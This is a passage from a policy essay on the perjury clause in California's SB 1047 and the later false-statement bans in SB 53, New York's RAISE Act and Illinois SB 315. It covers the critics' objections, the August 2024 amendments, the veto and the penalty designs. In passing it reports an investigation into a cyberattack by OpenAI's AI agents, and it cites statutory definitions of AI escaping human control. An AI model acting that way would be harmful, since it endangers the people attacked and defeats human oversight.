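The same principle answers part of Ng's concern about hindsight. In a perjury trial, the jury would decide whether the executive believed her safeguards were reasonable, and it might have to acquit her even if it found them inadequate. If she did not know what harms her model might cause, she could say so in the certification. Ng was also right that expert advice would help, since it would be evidence of what the executive honestly believed. But hindsight could still affect the verdict, because jurors who have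 just heard about a catastrophe may doubt that she ever thought the risk was low.

Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 1047 is a troubling development for AI governance* raised a related fear that the authorities would decide arbitrarily which mistakes were honest. Officials could not have convicted anyone on their own, but a prosecutor would have had considerable freedom in choosing whom to investigate. Brookings noted a similar warning that an ambitious prosecutor could use the clause against a company. An honest executive would have had a strong defense at trial, but she might have spent months under investigation first.

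## What else did critics say the clause would do?

The clause could have done harm even if juries had acquitted every honest executive, because people who fear an investigation change what they build and write.

### Prosecutors with a weak case

In *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (Frazier, Wiener and Patja, 2024), a podcast interview, Wiener said the Attorney General was really the one who would enforce the bill. That was true of its civil penalties, but California leaves perjury prosecutions mostly to its 58 elected district attorneys. After an AI disaster, an ambitious district attorney could have opened a perjury investigation without waiting for the Attorney General to decide the case was worth bringing.

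Brookings pointed out that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and win convictions even more rarely, because intent is hard to prove. This is only partly reassuring, because the low rate comes from ordinary cases and may not hold after a citywide blackout. The legislature could have met much of this objection by requiring the Attorney General's consent to any prosecution over a safety certification.

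The Senate Appropriations Committee expected incarceration costs to be small. The newsletter From the New World, which opposed the bill, quoted the committee's estimate of "hundreds of thousands of dollars" for counties, which suggests a few prisoners at most.

The newsletter Hyperdimensional raised a more specific fear, that the new Frontier Model Division would write the jury instructions for perjury trials. The spring text did tell the division to draft model jury instructions, taking into account factors such as how rigorous a company's safety protocol was and whether following it might have avoided "a particular harm". But the factors the newsletter quoted fit a lawsuit over damage much better than a perjury trial, because none of them concerns what the signer knew or believed, which is the central issue in perjury.

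Andreessen Horowitz (2024) added that vague laws may be unconstitutional, particularly when they carry criminal penalties. But honestly misreading a vague duty is not perjury, so this argument applied less to the perjury clause than the firm implied.

### Fear of any criminal exposure

Fear of liability could change developers' behavior even if the fear was mistaken. Andreessen Horowitz predicted a "chilling effect" on developers worried about liability, and Ng, in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, expected some of them to stop releasing cutting-edge products. Reason Foundation thought the threat might make developers less bold.

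Wiener replied in the interview that people can already sue AI developers, and that the liability developers face today is far broader than anything in his bill. This addresses concerns about money but does little to address concerns about prison, since a company can pay damages for an executive but can't serve a prison sentence for her.

A better reply is that the clause threatened very few people. Senior executives would have signed the yearly certification, so ordinary researchers had little to fear. The critics themselves also caused some of the fear. A founder who believed their claim about jail might well have left the field or the state, although the law gave her no reason to.

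Wiener also recalled that opponents of California's 2018 privacy law had predicted that technology companies would leave the state en masse, which never happened. The comparison is imperfect because businesses did not have to make risk filings under penalty of perjury in that law's early years. Accountable AI's *SB 1047*, a newsletter post on the bill's possible chilling effects, acknowledged that companies could not be sure what counted as complying with some of the bill's requirements. It still found the argument that the bill would chill development unconvincing, both for the large developers it targeted and for startups.

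Hesitation isn't always harmful. If an executive delays a release because she can't find out whether her staff ran the tests, the clause is doing what its supporters wanted. The clause is harder to defend if a careful executive has checked everything and still won't sign because her lawyer can't promise that nobody will investigate her. The bill never took effect, so nobody knows how common such executives would have been.

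### Longer filings that tell the state less

Andreessen Horowitz's best objection was that lawyers would tell executives to include "a litany of risks" in the filing, which would dilute the information. An executive has more to fear from omitting a danger than from listing an extra one, and a regulator who receives a long list of remote dangers may miss a serious one.

The firm said that this had already happened under other disclosure rules, and cited *Regulation-induced Disclosures* (Impink, Paananen and Renders, 2021). The study examined 10-K filings, the annual reports that US public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. It compared an index of how much disclosure new rules had required of each company with the performance of the financial analysts who followed that company. On average, analysts took longer, made less accurate forecasts and disagreed more with each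 other when the index was higher.

However, analysts' decisions improved as required disclosures increased from a low level, and got worse only above a certain point. Andreessen Horowitz's footnote quoted the decline but left out the improvement. That omission matters because governments knew very little about frontier models in 2024, so SB 1047 would probably have started in the range where more disclosure helps.

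The study also measured the effect of having more rules, so it can't show whether the threat of prison makes lawyers pad a filing more than the threat of a fine does. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Ever-Expanding 10-K* has the same limit. It found that the median 10-K had more than doubled in length over two decades, mostly because of new requirements, including one to disclose risk factors. Risk-factor sections are the closest parallel to SB 1047's list of critical harms, and they grew long under rules that mostly expose companies to civil suits. Removing the words "under penalty of perjury" from a filing would therefore leave much of the padding in.

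Impink and colleagues found that overload was worse for analysts who had less experience, followed more companies or had fewer resources. The Frontier Model Division would have been new to the work but would have had only a few companies to follow.

The division could also have reduced some of the problem by prescribing the format of the yearly certification, which the spring text allowed it to do, in the copy titled *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence*. A form requiring the five most serious risks, with a rough probability for each, would have been much harder to pad than an open-ended one.

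### Who can afford the lawyers

Andreessen Horowitz argued that the certification would raise costs for everyone and drive the market toward the biggest firms. It wrote that large software companies have "armies of lawyers", while startups have to hire expensive outside counsel and spend most of their money on computing power. Ng made a similar point about teams without revenue.

This objection is much weaker because the bill covers newly trained models only if they cost more than $100 million to train. If the certification required $1 million of legal advice, that would be less than 1% of the training cost.

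Andreessen Horowitz replied that even early-stage startups "routinely" exceed $100 million in training costs. It cited several companies it funded that had raised well over that amount. But raising $100 million is different from spending it all on one model, which would leave no money for salaries.

The firm also warned that the thresholds would soon cover many more companies. It said that Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 and probably OpenAI's GPT-4 already exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations. None of these models came from a small startup. The comparison was also wrong, because the bill applied that number to the computing power used to fine-tune a covered model, and these models passed it in their original training.

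Other critics made nearly the opposite complaint. The International Center for Law & Economics published a coalition letter signed mainly by free-market groups, including the Abundance Institute, the R Street Institute and the Competitive Enterprise Institute. The signers wrote that computing costs fall so fast that a competitor could train an equally large model six months later for less than $100 million and escape regulation entirely, which they called nonsensical. This may be unfair to the company that went first, but it helps startups, and Brookings explained that the price condition was there partly to protect smaller companies as computing got cheaper.

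The letter was right that the cost of a training run is not always clear. Its signers feared that the Frontier Model Division would go through companies' finances to find out.

#### The dispute over fine-tuning

Andreessen Horowitz had a stronger argument about companies that modify someone else's model. It said the bill covered fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". The definition of "developer" summarized by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection supports that reading, although Brookings called it a misreading of the word. For a model created by fine-tuning a covered model, the bill set a minimum amount of computing power but no minimum cost.

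At a price of $100 million for 10^26 operations, that minimum would have cost about $30 million. If computing became ten times cheaper, it would cost $3 million, which many startups could afford. So the gap was small in 2024 but would have grown. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Wiener closed it by exempting anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model from the bill's obligations, and no agency could change that figure.

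The firm overstated the law's reach when it added that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to it. A startup that made small changes to Llama would not have become its developer. Brookings's criticism applies much better to this claim.

From the New World predicted that the bill would "permanently entrench" large AI companies, partly because the version the Senate passed also covered cheaper models that performed as well as the largest ones, so an efficient startup could not avoid the bill by spending less. This was a good objection in May, but the June 5 amendment removed the performance test.

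Wiener thought the idea of regulatory capture, in which big companies shape a law to keep out competitors, made little sense because Google and Meta opposed the bill. Their opposition is some evidence of what they wanted, but it doesn't show that the costs would have fallen evenly, since a large company can dislike a rule even if it hurts smaller rivals more.

### Models that anyone can download

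Critics who favored open-source AI objected particularly to certifications about future harm. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch how people use it and cut off a user who is planning an attack, but it can't do either once it publishes the model for download.

The coalition letter argued that the bill's mixture of precaution and liability, "both criminal and civil", was incompatible with how people have built open-source software for decades. The signers expected the bill to phase out open models near the frontier, and they thought safety research would suffer because much of it depends on inspecting such models.

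Brookings noted that in 2024 a committed person could strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. An executive who knew this could not honestly have certified that the safeguards would survive modification. If she had reported the weakness, her company would have had trouble showing that the release posed no unreasonable risk.

That difficulty comes from the safety duty, and making the executive swear to her answer only stops her from hiding it. For at least one critic, the perjury clause was also a secondary grievance. After the August amendments, From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* acknowledged that the bill had improved on criminal liability, but still opposed it because the remaining fines could bankrupt a small company.

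### Whether the requirement was new

Andreessen Horowitz wrote that it knew of no government that had ever required software developers to certify their products' risks under penalty of perjury before the products went on sale. California already had a very similar requirement for self-driving cars.

A manufacturer that wants to put driverless vehicles on California's public streets must file the state DMV's *Application for Permit to Deploy Autonomous Vehicles on Public Streets*. On the 2020 form, someone at the company initials 15 statements and signs the whole document under penalty of perjury. One statement is that the manufacturer has tested the vehicle and "is satisfied that the autonomous vehicle is safe for deployment on public roads", and another is that the vehicle meets current industry standards for resisting cyberattacks. The company makes these statements before deployment,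 and they are largely about software.

The form is narrower than SB 1047's certification. The company states whether it is satisfied, which is a fact about its own judgment, and doesn't have to estimate how many people its cars might kill. It also completes the form after testing, while some of SB 1047's duties began before a company had trained a model.

California's rules for oil pipelines are a closer match for the forecasts executives would have made under SB 1047. Under *Risk Analysis*, a section of the California Code of Regulations in force since October 2020, pipeline operators near environmentally sensitive parts of the coast must work out the consequences of a worst-case spill. An executive must then certify under penalty of perjury that the information is true and that "the plan is both effective and feasible". If the executive has no background in risk analysis, a manager who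 does must also sign. Certifying that the plan is effective means making a prediction about a disaster that has not happened.

The pipeline wording begins "to the best of my knowledge and belief", which protects a signer who turns out to be wrong. The Frontier Model Division could have put the same phrase on its own form.

California has since extended the practice to more software. Under privacy rules that took effect in January 2026, many businesses must assess the privacy risks of what they do with personal data. Skadden's *California's Risk Assessment and Cybersecurity Audit Certification Requirements* (2026) notes that this includes using the data to train automated decision-making technology. The first filings are due by April 2028, and an executive must declare under penalty of perjury that they are true.

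The California Privacy Protection Agency, which wrote these rules, first proposed that an executive certify that she had reviewed, understood and approved all the company's risk assessments. It dropped that requirement to make the rules simpler for businesses. The executive now declares that the company carried out the assessments and that basic information about them, such as how many there were, is correct. If the agency or the Attorney General demands the full reports, the company has 30 days to hand them over. SB 1047 could have used the same design, requiring sworn statements about facts but leaving assessments of risk unsworn.

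So the firm was right only in a narrow sense. Executives had been required to swear to the safety of risky products before, though not to a broad estimate of what a general-purpose AI model might do.

### The case for a named signer

Supporters of a personal penalty can argue that it works mainly by giving executives a strong reason to check that a statement is true before they sign it, since they could go to prison if it is false.

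Law firms already give this kind of advice about the privacy rules. Alston & Bird (2026) tells companies to choose their signers early and make sure they know enough to sign accurately. Baker McKenzie's *Now It's Personal* suggests "sub-certifications", in which managers vouch for their own parts of the business before the executive vouches for the whole. Companies do something similar for their financial statements.

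In the earlier example of a company that ran seven of its ten safety tests, the chief technology officer would ask the head of testing for a signed statement that all ten were complete. Because his own name would be on the statement, the head of testing would ask the engineers for the logs. Somebody would probably notice the three missing tests in time to run them.

The same paperwork can also protect an executive who would rather not know. Signed statements from her staff are good evidence that she honestly believed the filing, even if she doubted one of them and chose not to check it. Baker McKenzie also advises companies to consider updating their liability insurance to cover signers' good-faith errors, which would slightly weaken the incentive. These firms sell this kind of advice, so it shows what lawyers recommend, not what executives do.

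The Privacy Protection Agency said it used the perjury formula because it expected the threat to deter false or incomplete filings and wanted accountability "at the highest levels of the business". It offered no data on whether such threats work.

The penalties can also be defended as fair. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, which judged the bill a good-faith effort, summarized them as fines for failing in a safety duty and perjury only for purposefully lying about it. Under this division, the company pays for poor safety work, and only people who lie risk prison. Brookings's point about the scale of the possible harm supports the same division, even if prosecutors would rarely bring charges. If a lie on a driver's license application can be perjury, it is hard to justify a lighter penalty for lying about whether a model can help make a biological weapon.

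## Why was the perjury clause removed, and what replaced it?

Wiener removed the clause in August 2024, in a package of concessions to critics in the AI industry. He announced that civil penalties for lying would replace it. The final bill barely provided them, because a developer that lied in its safety statement would have faced the bill's main penalty only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent risk.

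### The August amendments

The bill's last Assembly committee was Appropriations, which considers what bills would cost the state. On August 15 the committee went through 315 Senate bills in one hearing. CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2024), shows that the chair, Buffy Wicks, spent a couple of sentences on SB 1047. She announced changes to its reporting and auditing rules and a narrower version of CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, but did not mention perjury. The committee passed the bill 11 to 3, according to the California Legislature.

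In a press release, Wiener wrote that he was replacing criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones, that opponents had misrepresented the perjury clause, and that a civil penalty was enough to deter lying to the government. His complaint about opponents was fair, at least for Y Combinator's letter, but it shows only that the clause had become politically hard to defend. The deterrence claim matters for the law, and it depends on the bill containing a civil penalty for lying to the government.

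News coverage repeated the description. THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported that the bill "now imposes only civil penalties for false statements to authorities", and ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle* gave a similar account. Wicks had said that the amended text would go online the following Monday, August 19, so anyone writing before then had to rely on summaries.

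The same package abolished the Frontier Model Division and changed the bill's safety standard from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", the ordinary test in negligence cases. It also stopped the Attorney General from seeking civil penalties for violations that caused no harm and posed no imminent threat. This limit, which Wiener presented as a separate concession, largely undid the civil penalty for lying that he had just announced.

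The perjury clause was probably not dropped to save money. Wicks said the budget was tight, but the Senate's committee had expected incarceration to cost little.

### What Anthropic had asked for

Wiener said the amendments responded to Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and to others. In a letter to Wicks on July 23, Anthropic (2024) had offered to support the bill if the legislature made a long list of changes. One, listed among the "minor changes", was to remove "mentions of criminal penalties or legal terms like 'perjury'", which the company considered unnecessary for the bill's main aims.

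Anthropic mainly objected to what it called pre-harm enforcement, in which the state could sue a company for large sums over inadequate precautions even if nothing had gone wrong. It argued that nobody yet knew the best precautions. Its own safety policy was less than a year old, and the company had found many ambiguities the first time it applied the policy to a product launch. Anthropic wanted developers to write their own plans and the state to hold them liable if a weak plan contributed to a catastrophe.

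But Anthropic proposed that the state should still be able to act before any harm occurred if a company made materially false statements about its safety plan. The state could also act if a company failed to write, publish or follow a plan, or if there was an imminent risk of catastrophe. Anthropic wanted to focus the bill's whistleblower protections on false statements and failures to follow safety plans, because employees' reports would help the state enforce those rules.

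This distinction was sensible because a state official may not know which tests a new model needs, but she can find out whether a company ran the tests it said it ran. Anthropic was asking the legislature to drop the criminal penalty but keep some way to punish lies before any harm occurred. Wiener agreed to drop the criminal penalty, but the limit on penalties for harmless violations made no exception for lies.

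### The statement of compliance

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) kept the yearly certification but renamed it a statement of compliance and dropped the words "under penalty of perjury". A senior executive still had to sign the statement, which now went to the Attorney General.

The document's contents barely changed. It still included an assessment of critical harms and an account of how the signer had checked compliance. It no longer included an auditor's certificate, because the bill now required a separate audit every year from January 2026.

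These rules would probably have made a lie easier to catch. The auditor had to check compliance with the whole section, including the requirement to submit the statement. Developers also had to keep records of their tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. If a company had run only seven of the ten tests in its protocol, an auditor who asked for the records would have found three sets missing. The auditor would have had to report this, and the Attorney General could have demanded an unredacted copy of the report.

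The public might have been able to check too. The bill required developers to publish their protocols and audit reports with sensitive parts removed. It exempted the versions held by the Attorney General from public-records requests, but not the statement of compliance, so a journalist could at least have asked for it.

### Whether a harmless lie had a price

The Attorney General could sue over any violation of the bill, but the amount a violator could owe depended on who they were and, for developers, usually on the consequences of the violation.

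| Violation | Maximum civil penalty in the bill | Harm or imminent risk needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer breaks a safety or reporting duty | 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, then 30% for later violations | Yes |
| Developer breaks whistleblower rules that are also in the Labor Code | The amount in the Labor Code | No |
| Operator of a large computing cluster fails to check its customers | $50,000, then $100,000, up to $10 million for related violations | No |
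| Auditor misrepresents the results of an audit | $100,000 for later violations, up to $10 million for related violations | No |

If the company that ran seven of its ten tests had filed a statement that it had run them all, it would probably have violated the bill. The text did not expressly require the statement to be true, but it required the company to give the outcome of its risk assessment, and an invented outcome would not meet that requirement. If the violation caused no harm, the company would not have owed the 10% penalty.

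The Attorney General might have argued that the lie was itself an imminent threat to public safety. That argument would have been strongest if the missing tests were meant to check whether the model could help with biological weapons and the model was already on sale, since the false statement would have kept the state from stepping in. The company would have answered that any danger came from the model, not the false statement. A court might have accepted the Attorney General's argument if the model was dangerous, but would have been unlikely to if later testing showed that it wasn't.

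He could also have asked a court for an injunction, which might have ordered the company to run the missing tests and correct its statement. In a letter to Newsom on August 21, Anthropic (2024) noted that this power covered the entire bill and applied before any harm occurred, and worried that the state might overuse it. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backed the bill, thought the power was narrower, writing in the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. If he was right, a court might not even have ordered a company to correct a lie about a harmless model.

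The remaining remedies would have added little. A court could have declared that the company broke the law and made it pay the state's legal fees. Damages would have required a loss, and California allows punitive damages only on top of actual ones. The bill also let a court grant "any other relief" it thought appropriate, but a judge would probably not have used that provision to impose a penalty the legislature had reserved for harmful violations.

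The bill was stricter with auditors. It banned them from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in an audit report, and the state could seek a penalty even if no one was hurt. An auditor who wrote that the company had completed all ten tests, knowing that it had not, could have owed a penalty, even though the bill would not have penalized the company for the same statement.

The penalty clause had drafting mistakes. It specifically named paragraph (6) of the audit rules, which requires the developer to publish the audit report, when the drafters almost certainly meant paragraph (7), which bans misrepresentations. The error would have mattered little, because the clause also covered any intentional violation of the other paragraphs, and a knowing misrepresentation is intentional. The $50,000 limit for a first violation covered only the rules for computing clusters, so the bill set no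 separate limit for an auditor's first misrepresentation.

#### The ban on false statements

One provision of the final bill directly prohibited a developer from making "false or materially misleading statements related to its safety and security protocol", but only if the statement already violated the state's competition laws or another state law. The provision was in the whistleblower part of the bill, where the only penalty was for conduct that violated the Labor Code. A lie to the Attorney General about safety tests would not normally violate that code.

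The competition laws it cited include California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans fraudulent business practices and allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation without proof that anyone was injured. A false claim in a published protocol would fit that law fairly well because it could deceive the public. If only the Attorney General saw the filing, he would more likely have argued that breaking SB 1047 was itself an unlawful business practice. A court can count several violations in one case, but the penalty for a single false filing would have been trivial to a company that had spent more than $100 million on training.

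Describing the bill as imposing civil penalties for false statements was therefore misleading. Auditors could face such penalties, but developers could face them only when a violation had caused harm or was about to, or when another law supplied the penalty. The gap may have been accidental, since the two amendments that created it were made in response to different complaints. SB 53 later closed it by penalizing large developers for false statements whether or not anyone is hurt.

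A lie about testing would have mattered more after a disaster. A court could consider how faithfully a developer had followed its own protocol when deciding whether it had taken reasonable care. If the developer had signed a statement that it ran ten tests, and its records showed only seven, the statement would have been very damaging evidence.

### The existing law on false documents

Calvin's account of what would deter lying differed from the press release's. He wrote that the bill now imposed "no new criminal liability" and that statements of compliance would "conform with existing law on the submission of false documents to a public agency", but he did not name the law.

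He most likely meant section 115 of the California Penal Code, which makes it a felony to knowingly offer a false or forged "instrument" for filing in a public office. That section requires no oath or special wording. The final bill would have left such laws in force, because it stated that its enforcement section did not limit the application of other laws.

If section 115 applied, executives, including the founders who had feared prison, could still have been jailed after the amendment for knowingly filing a false statement. Wiener's announcement that the bill no longer had criminal penalties would still have been true, because the penalty was in another statute.

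It is far from certain that the section applied. The classic case is a forged deed. California courts have applied the section to other kinds of records, but no court has decided whether an AI company's safety statement is an "instrument". A defense lawyer could argue that much of the document was opinion, and that sending a report to the Attorney General is not filing an instrument in the way that recording a deed is. The perjury clause would have avoided this dispute.

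### What the concession achieved

Anthropic moved closer to supporting the bill. In its August letter, it called the new version about halfway between the original and what it had proposed, and said the benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It did not mention the perjury change, which it had called minor. It gave more weight to the abolition of the Frontier Model Division and the narrower rules on enforcement before harm.

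The letter also praised the bill for requiring companies to be honest with the public about their safety plans and test results. Anthropic wrote that nothing currently prevented companies from making misleading statements about either. That was an exaggeration, given the Unfair Competition Law, and the bill's honesty rule added little to existing law. But the duty to publish a protocol was an improvement, because outsiders can't show that a company broke a plan they have never seen.

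Most of the bill's organized opponents still opposed it after the amendments. In their *Floor Alert*, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies acknowledged that the amendments had "touched on" the penalty of perjury and the timing of training, but told legislators that most of their main concerns remained. They objected to liability for models that others build from a developer's model, to the rules for computing clusters and to vague standards. They also asked whether it could ever be "reasonable" to proceed when a developer could not rule out misuse by others. They wrote that no amount of "fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill, so probably no single amendment would have won them over.

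The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) urged a veto on August 22, saying the bill was premature and duplicated federal work. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), while Elon Musk and Anthropic cautiously supported it.

Some critics outside the industry were also dissatisfied. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told the Los Angeles Times (*This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears*, 2024) that the amendments seemed to be "more about optics than substance". He thought they appeased a couple of leading AI companies but did little for universities and open-source developers. On the day of the committee vote, eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto the bill. Four days later, in a letter to the Assembly's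 speaker, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the added flexibility and clarity but still saw substantial problems with the bill's basic design.

The Assembly passed the bill on August 28 by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate approved the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9. Senator Scott Wiener's office reported slightly different totals: 49 to 15 in the Assembly (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*) and 29 to 9 in the Senate (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*).

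There is little sign that removing the perjury clause was needed for these comfortable margins, although Christian Grose, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Los Angeles Times that some of the amendments might help the bill pass. The Senate passed the bill by 32 to 1 in May with the clause in it, and no committee that approved that version cast more than one vote against it. By the end of August the clause was gone, and eight more senators voted no. The campaign against the bill had grown in the meantime, so the removal did not necessarily cost any votes.

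Wiener had a better reason to make concessions before the bill reached the governor, who had not said whether he would sign it and could veto it regardless of the vote margin in the legislature. Even lukewarm support from a leading AI company could help counter the argument that the bill was unacceptable to the industry.

### The veto

The legislature sent the bill to Newsom on September 9, and he vetoed it on September 29. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, did not mention perjury, certifications or false statements. He came closest when he wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". He did not criticize the final bill's treatment of lying, though it fell well short of that standard.

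He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that it imposed strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether the model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

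Every one of these objections would have applied equally to the June version of the bill, with the perjury clause still in it.

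## What do the state laws now in force say about false statements?

California's SB 53 makes it illegal for frontier developers to lie about catastrophic risk, and New York and Illinois have since passed laws with almost the same ban. California's law has been in force since January 1, 2026, and the other two take effect on January 1, 2027. All three impose civil penalties of up to $1 million or $3 million for each false statement, and none requires anyone to swear that a safety report is true.

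### The ban that all three states share

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) prohibits any frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also prohibits large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, from making such a statement about whether they follow their own frameworks. The bill exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

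The current text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same bans and exemption. So does Illinois's SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. In each state, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The table shows the main differences.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
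|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty for a false statement | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| What the framework must describe | How the company "approaches" safety | "In detail", how the company "handles" safety | How the company "approaches" safety |
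| Yearly independent audit | Not required | Not required | Required |
| False details in the company's registration | No registration | $1,000 a day until corrected | $1,000 a day until corrected |

New York's demand for detail could matter more than its higher penalty. If a framework lists ten tests and the company skips three, its claim to have followed the framework is false. Almost no such claim can be false if the framework says only that the company tests its models appropriately. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces early on.

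The ban on false claims about catastrophic risk covers only claims about incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident would also have to involve a model giving expert-level help with a biological or similar weapon, escaping human control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A false claim that a chatbot is safe for children would normally fall outside this ban, however much harm it caused.

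The three laws require every frontier developer to tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but their penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers. A company with $400 million in revenue could train a model above the computing threshold and lie about its dangers without owing a penalty under any of the three laws. In California, the Attorney General could still try to sue the company under the Unfair Competition Law.

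Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 1, 2027 as the general start date for the Illinois law, but companies don't have to publish a framework under it until 2028. The ban on lying about compliance with a framework could still apply in 2027, because a company's California framework would also fit the Illinois definition.

### Honest mistakes, half-truths and silence

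None of the three bans includes the word "knowingly", though New York's originally did. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and signed a rewritten version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The National Law Review described the earlier text as prohibiting developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in documents they produced under the act.

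Under the rewrite, the Attorney General no longer has to prove what the company knew, and the ban now covers statements outside the required documents. But companies gained the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith, and the ban no longer mentions omissions.

California's exemption was also a late addition. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed it among the amendments to SB 53, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

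The laws don't specify who has to prove that a statement was honest and reasonable. Courts usually put the burden of proof on the party claiming an exemption. If they did so here, a company would have to produce the test results or expert advice behind its statement, which it should have anyway. Forecasts would be the hardest statements to support, because experts disagree widely about catastrophic risk.

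A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, worried that the law's ban on false statements would lead AI companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. The commenter thought the problem would be worse for views that contradict prevailing opinion, as happened with COVID-19. This concern is fair for interviews and blog posts, which are voluntary, but much weaker for the documents the laws require, because a large developer also breaks the law if it leaves out its risk assessments. A court would also struggle to call a forecast unreasonable if respected researchers shared it.

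The word "misleading" covers many half-truths that perjury law does not. The earlier sentence about nine tests for biological weapons risk, which left out a failed tenth, would very likely be misleading under SB 53. It would also be hard to defend as honest if the executive knew about the tenth test.

A company that says nothing has made no false statement, but it can still face the same maximum penalty if it had a duty to disclose, for example if it fails to report a critical safety incident or leaves the required summaries out of a transparency report. If no duty applies, a large developer can stay silent about a worrying result without breaking any of these laws.

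Companies may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must generally describe what they removed and why, and must keep the full version for five years. A company that redacted a failed test as a trade secret would therefore have to keep the unredacted result, which could be used as evidence against it.

### Easier to break than perjury law, with a milder punishment

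A false statement in a blog post, a podcast interview or a sales presentation could violate the state laws, even if the government never received it. Unlike written perjury, a violation doesn't require a signed document.

A lie to an agency is material if it could influence the agency's decision. Materiality is harder to judge for a lie in a blog post, which has many readers and usually doesn't require a decision from any of them. The laws don't define "materially", so a court would have to choose whose decisions count. That choice could matter for a technical claim that only a regulator would understand, but it would rarely matter for a lie about whether safety tests took place, which could influence customers, investors and officials alike.

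Cooley's *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (2026) points out that the RAISE Act exposes developers to misrepresentation risk in two places. They publish frameworks and transparency reports, and they send the state confidential risk summaries and incident reports. State officials can compare the two. If a company told the public that a model poses little risk but told the state that it can't rule out a serious cyberattack, it would need to explain the discrepancy.

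The penalties are small for companies of this size. Suppose the company that ran seven of its ten tests claims in a transparency report, a confidential summary and a blog post that it ran all ten. If a court treated these as three violations, the maximum penalty would be $3 million in California. It would be $7 million in New York or Illinois if the second and third statements count as later violations even though no court has ruled on the first. Neither law settles that question.

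A $7 million penalty is 1.4% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that could owe it, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. At the signing of SB 315, Illinois Attorney General Kwame Raoul conceded that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough" but called it a beginning step, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*.

As in California, the penalties in New York and Illinois fall on the company and leave the executive who made the statement alone.

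### Who gets to see the confidential reports

Large developers must regularly send each state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, by default every three months. All three laws exempt these summaries from public-records requests, so far fewer people could catch a false statement in one than in a public blog post.

In California, the summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, which must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The Attorney General, the only official who can sue, does not receive them automatically. SB 53 expressly lets the Office of Emergency Services pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to other agencies, but that clause does not mention the summaries.

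New York's law is better designed on this point because it lets the state's AI office share the summaries with other government bodies and requires the office to consider sending them to the Attorney General. In Illinois, the Attorney General helps set up the reporting system and shares the duty to keep the summaries secure, which suggests that he will have access to them.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, probably doesn't need to depend on the emergency office, since he has his own investigative powers. In late September 2026, he served a subpoena on OpenAI as part of an investigation into a cyberattack by its AI agents, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). But he needs a reason to investigate a company, and a convincing false summary would not give him one.

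In a Carnegie report, Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law, under which companies design their own safety practices and government bodies can check their claims. The statute provides less clearly for verification than for trust, since it requires no inspections or audits. They also conclude that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three states' laws for the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument for letting companies write their own safety plans. Choosing disclosure over detailed rules also makes false statements more serious, because the state has little else to rely on if the disclosures are untrue.

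### Whether any filing must be sworn

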